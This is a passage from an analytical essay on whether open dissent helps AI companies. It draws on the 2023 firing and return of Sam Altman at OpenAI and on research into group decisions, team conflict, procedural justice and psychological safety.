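Hardly anyone checked Sutskever's memo. It included second-hand claims about why Altman had left a previous job and what OpenAI's lawyer had said about the safety review. Sutskever told the lawyers questioning him that he had taken both claims from Murati without thinking to ask the people concerned. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but didn't know whether they did. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

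On 16 November 2023 Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees did not receive the memo or learn that Murati had supplied much of its content. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor. Murati had told the directors that she would serve only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself but didn't realize it.

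Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, had invested $10 billion that year, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he too "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he called the firing "amateur city". Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

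Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Within days, Field writes, more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's interview at a Bloomberg conference, puts the number at more than 700 of about 770 employees, so by either count at least nine in ten signed.

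Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Sutskever "deeply regrets" his part in the firing and was threatening to quit. CTech quoted him as saying at the trial that without his change of heart "the company would be destroyed".

Sutskever testified that during the weekend, Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, discussed a proposal to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said he was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

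OpenAI restored order by replacing most of the people who had tried to exercise authority over Altman. The directors had replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, who lasted only days. Altman then returned under a reconstituted board, without Toner or McCauley. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella played a key role in bringing Altman back and choosing the new directors, and he acknowledged discussing 14 possible candidates with colleagues. A special committee of the new board later hired a law firm to investigate the firing.

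According to California Insider, Altman has since said that the directors had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

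### Whether dissent or secrecy did the damage

On one reading, dissent divided OpenAI. Two of its most senior people lost confidence in the chief executive and collected evidence against him. Days after the board acted on that evidence, the company stood to lose nearly all its staff to Microsoft. The feared effects all appeared at once. The board's decision was reversed after five days, executives and directors turned against each other, and Microsoft had to deal with a company that had named two new chief executives over one weekend, while the staff gained the power to veto the board's decisions.

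Supporters of open dissent tend to overlook that veto. The letter was itself an act of open dissent, probably the largest in the industry's history, and it overturned a decision by the people whose job was to oversee Altman. Employees who signed had not seen the evidence, and some may also have signed because they liked Altman or stood to lose a planned share sale. Open dissent can free people to object, but it can also put pressure on them to conform. Once hundreds of colleagues were posting hearts online in support of Altman's return, it can't have been easy to be one of the few who didn't sign.

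The other reading is that hidden dissent did the damage. Until the firing, nearly everything happened in private conversations, so colleagues who could have corrected or confirmed the claims never heard them, and Altman couldn't answer them. Afterwards the directors had almost no support because they hadn't explained themselves. The employees' letter supports this reading, since their complaint that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised their work and undermined the mission was about procedural justice. Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

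But there were reasons for the secrecy. Murati had tried raising her concerns directly, and a section of Sutskever's memo was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If she and Sutskever were right about Altman, they had good reason not to start a debate in a company channel. People hide their objections from a leader they already distrust, so it doesn't help much to say they should have been more open. Boards also normally discuss dismissing a chief executive in private. A public thread on whether Altman was a liar could have split the company just as badly, though more slowly.

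Secrecy still seems to explain more of the collapse than dissent does. The directors could have kept their discussions private until the vote and then given staff and Microsoft their reasons, and nobody has explained convincingly why they didn't. A full explanation might not have changed how many employees signed, but it would have given them something besides loyalty to Altman on which to base their decision. Secrecy doesn't explain the distrust that came first, though, so we can't conclude from the crisis that open argument would have saved the company.

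Most of the witnesses were defending their own conduct. Sutskever's account of Altman is more credible than most because it went against his own interests. When he testified at the trial, he held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His claim that he changed sides to save OpenAI is easier to doubt because it makes his reversal look better, although Murati also said the company would probably have fallen apart.

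Altman's return restored his authority but did not settle the issues in dispute. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team. Sutskever and Murati also left that year. Murati had helped to undo one of OpenAI's few structural checks. In June 2026 she argued that AI has too few of them, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

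### What this view predicts

If open challenge divides companies, we would expect labs that allow it to decide more slowly, reverse more decisions, split into rival camps and lose partners. Evidence that any of these sometimes happens is not enough to confirm the concern, because some delays and reversals are improvements.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower decisions | Objections hold up a release or a policy, which then goes ahead unchanged | The delay fixes a problem that leaders had missed |
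| Reversals | Leaders give way to keep particular people | Leaders change course because of new information, or hold firm and keep their staff |
| Rival camps | The same people oppose each other on unrelated questions | Allies on one question are opponents on the next |
| Lost partners | A government or customer walks away because it can't tell who speaks for the company | Partners complain but sign anyway |

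All four also happen at companies where nobody contradicts the chief executive, so counting them at Anthropic or OpenAI would prove little without a comparison. Google may offer one, because Pichai told staff in his memo to argue less. If the critics are right, Google should have had fewer of these troubles after April 2024 than before, and fewer than its more argumentative rivals. The arguments also should not have simply moved into private conversations, as they did at OpenAI before the board acted.

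## Whether disagreement improves group decisions or delays them

Nobody knows for certain which of Anthropic's or OpenAI's decisions were right, so the companies' history can't easily show whether arguing improved those decisions. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving small groups a decision with a known best answer, then comparing the groups that disagree with those that don't.

Many of these experiments use a "hidden profile", a problem in which a group has enough facts between its members to find the best option, but no member has enough alone. Suppose three colleagues have to choose between two sites for a data centre. Site A has four merits, and all three colleagues know all four. Site B has six, but each colleague knows only two, which the others don't know. Each therefore counts four merits for A and two for B, and prefers A. If they pooled what they knew, they would count six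 for B and choose it.

All three would vote for A. Discussion may not help much either, because people who find they already agree have little reason to keep talking. Any of the three can also bring up a merit of A, whereas each merit of B comes up only if one particular person mentions it.

Now suppose one colleague prefers B, perhaps because one of the two merits she knows matters a lot to her. She can't prove her case, since she too knows four merits of A and only two of B. But the others have to explain why they reject B, which makes them think about what they know of it. One adds his two merits, which brings B level with A at four, and the third colleague's two put B ahead, six to four. The dissenter might have helped even if she had been wrong. If she had argued for a third site, the group would still have had to compare the sites instead of agreeing at once on A, and B's merits might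 have come out.

### Experiments with one dissenter

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement improves group decisions, using 135 groups of three students. Each group acted as an airline's selection committee and chose a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. The students privately chose a favourite, and the researchers then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. The researchers gave another set of groups all the facts.

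| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three members favour the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and nobody favours the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one favours the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three members have all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement improved group decisions even when nobody began with the right answer. It helped far more when somebody did, although that person had no more information than the others. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts and just compared preferences and picked the candidate they all liked.

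The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is less certain. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups with such a dissenter still chose the wrong pilot. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports an earlier experiment in which groups of three chose a professor from three candidates. Only 5% of the groups with a lone dissenter found the best candidate, compared with none of the groups that agreed and half of those in which all three members disagreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the facts in that experiment favoured the best candidate less clearly, so groups had to bring out more of them to see who was best.

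A split into two camps may help a group less than a single dissenter does. In the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave some four-person groups facts that should have split them into two pairs, each favouring a different wrong option. Of these groups, 12% found the best option, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts pointed every member to the same wrong option. This is weak evidence because the intended split often failed to appear, but it gives labs a reason not to assume that conflict between factions will bring out the facts.

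The groups with all the facts did best, mostly because their members already favored the right candidate before the discussion began. A company may therefore gain more from letting staff read what their colleagues know than from encouraging them to argue. Staff can do both in Anthropic's notebooks, but they can't learn facts there that stay inside what Vendrov called the company's "silos".

The students also shared a goal, since a correct choice entered every member of the group into a raffle for music vouchers. This is close to how Dario Amodei describes Anthropic, where people share a mission and argue about how to achieve it. The study also weakens the objection that Anthropic hires people who think alike, because the students who did well agreed on the aim and disagreed only about the candidates. But colleagues at a company may also want promotion, or more computing power for their own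 project. Toma and Butera's *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* compared groups that cooperated with groups whose members had a reason to compete. The competitors held back facts that only they knew and were more reluctant to give up their first choice, and their groups made worse decisions.

### Sincere objections and assigned ones

If a single dissenter is useful, a company could appoint one. Many organisations appoint a "devil's advocate", whose job is to argue against the option the group favours, even if they privately agree with it.

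The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an appointed devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written. Two of the three shared the participant's view that the sum should be low. In some versions the third argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, so only the participant's belief about the speaker's sincerity differed.

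People who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought up further support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by measuring the number and quality of people's solutions, and varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than every version of the devil's advocate. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one challenger "liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong.

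Nemeth's experiments measured individuals' thinking rather than group decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the two might differ, and they cite reviews in which appointed critics did improve group decisions. An appointed critic is probably better than no critic, though not as good as someone who sincerely disagrees. Nemeth's set-up is closer than a face-to-face discussion to one way people encounter dissent at a lab, because her participants read objections from people they couldn't see, much as an Anthropic employee does when reading a thread in Amodei's channel.

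### Conflict in working teams

Unlike groups in laboratory experiments, which break up after an hour or so, colleagues have to go on working together. To study how disagreement affects work teams, researchers usually ask members how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and how much friction or anger there is (relationship conflict), then compare the answers with the team's performance.

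Three meta-analyses do not support the claim, taught in management textbooks by 2003, that task conflict is largely good for teams. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) combined 30 studies and concluded that task conflict was about as harmful as relationship conflict. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no overall link between task conflict and performance. The newest of the three, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers research up to January 2023 and finds a small negative link.

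| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit and colleagues | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no link. A correlation of −0.23 means that differences in task conflict statistically account for about 5% of the variation in performance between teams, while at −0.09 they account for less than 1%.

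The second analysis reached a milder conclusion than the first because it included more studies, especially of decision-making teams. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013), a thesis that includes the second analysis, reports that using only the studies available to De Dreu and Weingart produced the same general pattern they had found. Only five of those early studies were of decision-making teams, compared with 23 in the larger set. The results for task conflict were also more favorable in studies that measured decision quality or financial results than in those that used broader ratings of performance. People who have just been arguing may rate their team harshly even if it decided well.

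De Wit's result for top management teams offers little support for open dissent. Task conflict had a slightly positive correlation with performance in those teams (+0.09) and a negative one in teams lower down (−0.21), but the top-team figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. Yuan and colleagues later included more studies and found no noticeable difference between top teams and others. Even if the result had held up, it would have supported argument only among executives, not between them and everyone else.

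The analyses also disagree about which kinds of work suffer most. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict did the least harm in teams doing routine production, which they attributed to such work requiring less thought. De Wit and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of work, and Yuan and colleagues found that production and service teams suffered most. An AI lab therefore can't cite the creative nature of research as proof that argument is safe for its staff.

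These averages are a poor guide to any particular company. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in about four-fifths of settings the true correlation for task conflict lies between −0.48 and +0.30, so such conflict could help some teams a good deal and badly damage others. Country explains a little of the difference, with conflict doing less harm in more individualistic cultures. That is mildly encouraging for labs in the United States.

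It is also unclear whether conflict causes poor performance or results from it, since a failing team has more to argue about. De Dreu and Weingart suspected that this explained a good part of their result. Yuan and colleagues found a stronger negative link between conflict and performance when researchers measured both at the same time, and when team members rated their own performance. Both patterns suggest that some of the apparent damage comes from how the studies were done.

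A more basic problem with using these studies to judge Anthropic is that they measured how much people disagreed, not whether they were free to disagree. A team may report little task conflict because its members agree or because they fear the boss. The surveys group both kinds of team together, although open dissent is supposed to help the second kind.

### When an argument about work becomes personal

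Task conflict and relationship conflict tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.54 in the studies that De Dreu and Weingart reviewed. Task conflict had a correlation of −0.35 with performance where the two were closely linked, but only −0.10 where the link was weaker. De Wit and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. All three reviews compared whole studies rather than individual teams, so they can't prove that a team does worse when its arguments turn personal, but that is the most natural explanation.

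An argument about the work can become personal because people take criticism of an idea as a judgement on their ability. Someone who has defended a training method for months may hear "this won't scale" as "you aren't very good at this". They may then read hostility into later messages that contain none, and think more about the critic than about the method. In experiments by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst, people who expected a hostile negotiation thought less flexibly and creatively than people who expected a cooperative one. De Dreu and Weingart concluded that a little conflict gets people thinking, but more of it uses up the attention they need for the task.

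Tony Simons and Randall Peterson found in 2000 that task conflict and relationship conflict were less closely linked in teams whose members trusted one another. De Dreu and Weingart thought task conflict could do good only where trust, openness and psychological safety were all fairly high. This fits Amodei's account, in which trust comes first, better than Avasare's. A lab that copied the practice of open argument without that trust might get only relationship conflict.

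The survey evidence on trust is worse for Avasare. In de Wit's analysis, teams with more task conflict had much less trust among their members (a correlation of −0.45) and less commitment to the group (−0.31). The same people usually answered both sets of questions, so a bad mood could have lowered their trust and raised their reports of conflict. Distrustful people also argue more. But if arguing about the work generally built trust among colleagues, at least a few of these studies should show it clearly. Only one stood out as positive, and de Wit excluded it.

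How people argue may matter as much as how often. Most researchers have used a questionnaire about "conflict" and "disagreement" in general. Yuan and colleagues found that a newer one, about debates and discussions of ideas, gave more favourable results for performance and a weaker link with personal friction. A message asking what evidence supports a release date is clearly about the work. The objection in Avasare's story was about how Amodei had phrased something at a meeting, which is closer to personal friction, so encouraging messages like it is riskier than encouraging questions about safeguards.

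### Fast decisions in computer firms

Even a better decision may come too late. In 1984 Gavilan Computer, which had raised $31 million and held an early technical lead, went bankrupt after a series of delays. One executive said, "We missed the window." Eisenhardt (1989) tells this story in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* before asking why some firms in the same industry decided much faster than others.

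Earlier researchers had blamed slow decisions on thorough analysis, the involvement of too many people, and disagreement. A study of 25 major decisions found that disagreements interrupted decision-making, and another, of British organisations, found that opposition from powerful factions slowed it. Eisenhardt and her colleagues interviewed the whole top team at each of eight microcomputer firms with between 50 and 500 employees, and traced one or two important decisions at each. Four firms took between six weeks and four months to decide, while the other four took between six and 18 months.

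The fast firms looked at more current information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. Their chief executives heard from the whole team but relied most on experienced counsellors. The way firms ended conflict, rather than conflict itself, separated the fast from the slow.

Two of the slow firms went wrong in opposite ways. At the one Eisenhardt calls Alpha, the chief executive alone decided whether to develop an IBM-compatible computer, and the decision still took a year. At Omicron, where a vice president recalled that "consensus was very important", the executives took a year to decide whether they needed a new strategy and another six months to choose one. At Triumph, one of the fast firms, a vice president said the chief executive "listens, makes up his mind, and does it". Triumph chose a new strategic direction in six weeks.

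Eisenhardt called the fast firms' method "consensus with qualification". The executives discuss the issue and try to agree. If they can't, the chief executive and the executive whose department is most affected decide, taking into account what the others have said, so nobody can delay the decision by refusing to agree. "Disagree and commit" is less precise because it covers how the losers should behave but not who ends the argument or when.

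Eisenhardt, Jean Kahwajy and L. J. Bourgeois later studied how well technology firms performed. According to de Wit's summary, firms whose top teams argued a lot about the work without personal hostility did better than firms with no conflict or a lot of personal conflict. Discouraging argument may also only hide it. In *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) found that executives did more covert manoeuvring where power was concentrated at the top, and that autocratic chief executives both did this themselves and provoked it in their subordinates. This resembles what happened at OpenAI before the board dismissed Altman.

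These studies are the best evidence against the idea that argument necessarily causes delay, but they are small, and eight firms can only suggest a pattern. Success may also have made some of the firms confident enough to decide quickly. The executives were choosing products and partners, and a computer maker that chose badly could lose its business. Speed is less clearly an advantage at an AI lab, where releasing a dangerous model too quickly may harm people who had no part in the decision.

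### From three students to 2,500 employees

None of this research examined a company where thousands of people argue in writing in front of everyone, so it fits Amodei's channel poorly. The closest match is probably between the executives in Eisenhardt's firms and a lab's senior leaders, since both are small groups making decisions under pressure from fast-moving rivals.

The most obvious difference is size. Yuan and colleagues found that the relationship between task conflict and performance was less favorable in larger teams, though even those teams were far smaller than a whole company. A bigger audience is more likely to include someone who has the missing fact, but it also adds people who will repeat what everyone knows. Repetition was a problem even in groups of three, where Schulz-Hardt's students mentioned 79% of the facts they all knew but only 55% of those that just one of them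 knew. In a thread with 200 replies, a leader could easily miss the one that contained something new.

Schulz-Hardt's groups took about ten minutes longer when their members disagreed. Reading dissent takes time too. If each of Anthropic's 2,500 employees spent ten minutes reading a thread, the company would use more than 400 working hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. That would be worthwhile if the thread stopped a bad release, but hard to justify if it concerned a phrase in a speech.

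Writing has a clear advantage because a thread preserves what people contribute, and a colleague who arrives two days later can still add to it. The students had to memorise their facts and hand back the sheets, so a group could lose a fact because someone forgot it. But the researchers had told the students that each of them knew something the others didn't, whereas an engineer reading Amodei's channel may assume they have nothing to tell leaders that the leaders haven't already heard.

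The students also had to decide unanimously, so a lone dissenter could hold up the group until the others dealt with the objection. This may be a large part of why dissent worked. An employee who objects in Amodei's channel cannot hold up a decision, which avoids Omicron's delays but may also lose much of the benefit of dissent.

The experiments also had right answers, and the students knew it. Tests could settle some disputes at a lab too, such as whether Anthropic's safety staff were right to fear that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make bioweapons. But researchers who disagree about whether people can keep control of much more advanced AI may have read the same papers and seen the same test results, and still disagree about what they imply. No colleague is holding back facts that would settle that dispute, so a longer argument could delay a decision without making it any better informed.

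## Whether people trust and follow leaders they can contradict

When no test can settle an argument, someone still has to decide, and some people will lose. Avasare's claim that public challenges lead to trust is mostly about those people. If they still trust Amodei and do the work willingly after losing an argument with him, open dissent strengthens organisational alignment even when it doesn't improve the decision.

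The management text *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer* describes consensus as people agreeing to help carry out a decision, even if they aren't completely satisfied with it. This is close to "disagree and commit", but also requires people to share a clear understanding of the reasons for the decision. Unlike an order, a public argument could supply those reasons.

### How losing a fair argument can build commitment

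Research on procedural justice began with courtrooms. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished process control, a litigant's chance to present their side, from decision control, power over the verdict. Litigants rarely get decision control, so they value process control as an indirect way to influence the verdict. *The Impact of Procedural Justice in Teams* (Colquitt, 1999) reviewed later research and found that the chance to speak improved people's reactions even to verdicts that went against them.

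There are two main explanations. The instrumental one is that people accept a loss today because they expect a fair process to serve their interests over time. The relational one is that people take a hearing as a sign that the group respects them, which they value whether or not they win. Tom Tyler's 1989 survey of people who had dealt with the police or the courts suggests that self-interest is only part of the explanation. Whether people thought they had had a say, and whether they thought the authorities were unbiased and ethical, helped to explain their opinion of those authorities even after Tyler controlled for the outcomes of their cases.

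If the instrumental explanation is right, an engineer who loses an argument to Amodei will stay committed only while they think they could win a later one. If the relational explanation is right, a respectful reply may be enough to keep even someone who never wins committed. That would make it easy for leaders to earn trust, including leaders who had no intention of listening.

Fair procedures seem to matter most to people who don't get what they want. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that a fair procedure had a stronger link with people's reactions when the outcome was bad or unfair. This supports Avasare's case, since the people whose trust is in doubt are those the decision has just gone against. It also means that a sham consultation does the most damage when the decision is unwelcome, as Anthropic's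 decision to drop its pledge on training must have been for some employees.

Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) ran the experiment closest to an argument at a lab, reported in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*. They studied how far leaders of existing management teams considered members' views and how far those views influenced the final decision. They expected both to make the process seem fairer to members, which would in turn increase their commitment to the decision, attachment to the team and trust in the leader.

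According to Colquitt's summary, the results supported all of this. Members thought the process was fairer when the leader considered their views, and this effect was stronger the more clearly those views had influenced the decision. Consideration also increased commitment and trust beyond the effect of influence.

The teams were small, though, and each leader gave every member equal attention, which no chief executive could do for 2,500 people. People can also commit more easily to a decision in an experiment than to a release they think is dangerous.

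### People who are consulted and ignored

Asking for people's views can backfire. Psychologists use the term "frustration effect", associated with Robert Folger, for cases in which people who are consulted and repeatedly ignored judge the process less fair than people who were never asked. Unlike people who never had a say, those who were ignored can't suppose that leaders didn't know about the problem, because they have explained it repeatedly.

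Folger's work on performance appraisals suggests why this might happen. He argued that people can judge a procedure by its "expected value", the outcome it typically produces. If Amodei's debates nearly always ended with the plan he started with, employees could reasonably see them as a way of announcing plans, even if he replied courteously.

The frustration effect can be reconciled with the finding that fair procedures help most when the outcome is bad, if the harm comes from repetition. An employee who loses once can assume the decision was close, but after five losses they have a record to judge by. The effect is also not inevitable, because in the Korsgaard experiment a leader's consideration helped even apart from any influence on the decision.

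Leaders at a large lab have to reject most objections, if only because many contradict each other, but they can control whether the people they overrule also feel ignored. *A Procedural Justice Model of Strategic Decision Making* proposes five principles for multinational companies, two of which apply here: subsidiaries should be able to challenge and refute head office's views, and head office should give a full account of its final decision. If a lab invited objections without explaining its decisions, people would have to guess what had happened to their objections.

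### Watching how leaders treat other people

Employees in an open channel also see how leaders answer everyone else, which may affect how fairly they feel treated themselves. In one experiment, participants felt most unfairly treated when the experimenter had refused them a choice and given it to someone else. In two earlier experiments, telling participants whether another person had had a say made no difference to how fair they thought their own treatment was. One of these was the original version of the same experiment, run by a different team, in which the researchers attributed a participant's lack of choice to chance rather than to the experimenter.

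Colquitt then tested the question in teams of four. The leader secretly worked for the researcher and followed a script that gave some members more say than others. Colquitt measured how fair members thought the process was and looked for signs of exit, voice, loyalty and neglect, a list that builds on Hirschman's terms. Of 22 statistically significant effects, 17 depended on how the leader treated a person's teammates, and five on the person's own treatment.

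This suggests that other people's treatment matters too, but not that it matters more to people than their own. Three of the four comparisons that Colquitt made involved teammates, so about 17 of the 22 effects would involve teammates even if all four mattered equally. Other people's treatment mattered less in teams whose members didn't need information from one another, so a researcher may care little about how Amodei answers someone in sales whose work doesn't affect theirs.

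Open dissent lets people see when a leader answers some critics more carefully than others, a problem that private objections mostly avoid. If Amodei writes four careful paragraphs to a famous scientist and a single line to a company lawyer, thousands of people can compare the two replies. The scientist may trust him more afterward, while the lawyer, and anyone who identifies with the lawyer, may trust him less. Leaders who answer in public therefore have to be fairly even-handed, which openness alone doesn't ensure.

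### What psychological safety is linked to

The larger body of research concerns psychological safety, which is easy to confuse with trust. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) write in *Psychological Safety* that trust means being willing to give others the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety means expecting to receive it. An Anthropic employee might trust Amodei completely and still expect colleagues to attack them for a clumsy post.

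Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. In a survey, 427 people from 51 teams rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Managers who received each team's work rated the team's performance and how much it learned, for example by seeking feedback.

Teams that felt safer reported much more learning (a correlation of 0.80). When the outside managers rated the teams, the correlation with safety was 0.60 for learning and 0.47 for performance. Teams that felt safer also tended to have leaders who coached and supported them (0.63). A member of one management team told Edmondson that people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought.

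Leaders' behavior didn't account for all the differences between teams, however. A help-desk team had persistent conflict although its leader reportedly tried to help, while a product team with a passive leader had energetic discussions. Edmondson also didn't test whether people carried out decisions they had opposed. Team members can feel safe admitting mistakes to one another even if nobody ever tells the chief executive that a strategy is wrong.

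Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. These are some of their results for individuals, after correction for measurement error:

| Linked with psychological safety | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in leaders | 6 | 0.39 |
| Commitment | 18 | 0.48 |
| Speaking up | 8 | 0.31 |
| Sharing information | 19 | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 18 | 0.43 |

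The results support open dissent less than they seem to. Commitment here means a general attitude to work, so it doesn't show that people supported a particular decision after arguing against it and losing. Psychological safety is also more weakly linked to speaking up than one might expect, given that the concept is largely about whether speaking up is safe. People clearly have other reasons for speaking up or keeping quiet.

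The numbers are probably too high as well. The two measurements came from different people in only 13% of the correlations, a weakness that the surveys of conflict share. The correlation between psychological safety and good relations with leaders was 0.45 when the same person reported both, but 0.29 when different people reported each. The correlation with performance was 0.40 for subjective ratings and only 0.07 for objective measures such as course results. Unpublished studies also found a much weaker link with performance than published ones (0.19 against 0.54).

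Another review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, covered 217 studies. All of them relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. This is a serious gap for anyone judging an AI lab, who needs to know whether people do contradict their leaders rather than whether they say they could.

More psychological safety is not always better, because it can reduce effort. *Slacking Off in Comfort* reports that it lowered motivation in groups with an individualistic outlook, whose members then spent less time on creative work and produced fewer ideas. This is unlikely to become a problem soon in a lab where people believe they are working on the most important technology in history.

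### Separating cause from association

The correlations don't show whether psychological safety produces trust or the reverse. Frazier and colleagues treat trust in leaders as one of the causes of safety, which again fits Amodei's account better than Avasare's. Safety and trust could also strengthen each other, but a survey taken once can't show that either. Or a company's success could explain the correlations by making its staff feel safe, trusting and committed. That would be hard to rule out at Anthropic, whose value more than doubled between February and June 2026.

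Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (2022, revised 2025), Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe studied more than 500 teams at a healthcare company, which INSEAD Knowledge identifies as the drug maker Sandoz. They encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and randomly varied what the meetings were about. Meetings about employees' psychological needs made people feel safer, while meetings about getting tasks done helped only where safety was already moderate. Managers can therefore create psychological safety, at least to some extent.

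A trial in Indian clothing factories tested whether a chance to complain can keep people from leaving. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (*Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 workers in 12 factory units just before an annual pay rise. On average, the workers expected about $23 more a month and got about $6. The researchers then picked half the workers at random for a confidential survey about their jobs, supervisors and pay, and told them the company wanted to know how satisfied they were.

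Those workers were 20% less likely to quit over the following months, even though they had not won a change in pay, and the effect was largest among the most disappointed. That is an impressive result for a survey, but these were low-paid workers with few other ways to complain, so it may have meant much more to them than another Slack thread would mean to an AI researcher. Adhvaryu and colleagues also measured quitting and absence, not trust, and people can stay in a job without trusting its leaders. They also cite Finnish evidence that putting workers' representatives on company boards had no effect on how many people left.

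Both trials used private conversations, so the best causal evidence that listening works comes from settings where colleagues couldn't see the objection or the reply. This complicates Avasare's case, because a lab might get much of the benefit from good managers and confidential surveys, without the risks of a public argument. Open dissent would have to add something more, such as letting people see that others share their concern or making it harder for leaders to forget what they have heard.

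### Fear and futility

People mostly stay silent because they fear that speaking up will hurt them or because they think it won't change anything. A company can reduce the fear by protecting people who object, but that won't help someone who believes, perhaps correctly, that leaders have already made up their minds.

A leader's apparent openness seems to reduce fear. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they saw their manager as open, largely because they felt safer, and leaders' behaviour made the most difference to the best performers. If the same is true at a lab, Amodei's encouragement will draw more objections from people who are already doing well, whom he was most likely to hear from anyway, than from those who are struggling or unnoticed.

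People bring some of the fear with them when they join. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson described unspoken rules that employees take for granted about speaking up, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, not going over the boss's head, and saying nothing without solid data or a solution. The employee in Avasare's story broke at least the first of these. A recruit from a more conventional company may read that Anthropic encourages challenges and still follow all these rules until they have seen several colleagues break them without harm. Open dissent has an advantage over private meetings here, because a private challenge can't show anyone else that challenging is safe.

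The rule about data and solutions could be especially harmful at a frontier developer. A researcher who has a vague but well-founded worry about a model may wait until they can prove it, and the company may release the model before then.

These fears have some basis. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of them, and were less likely to back their ideas. Managers saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. Amodei may enjoy an argument, but most of his employees report to someone else. If a researcher embarrasses a department head in a company-wide channel and the department head later decides on the researcher's promotion, Amodei's attitude offers little protection. Employees could become reluctant to dissent without anyone intending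 it.

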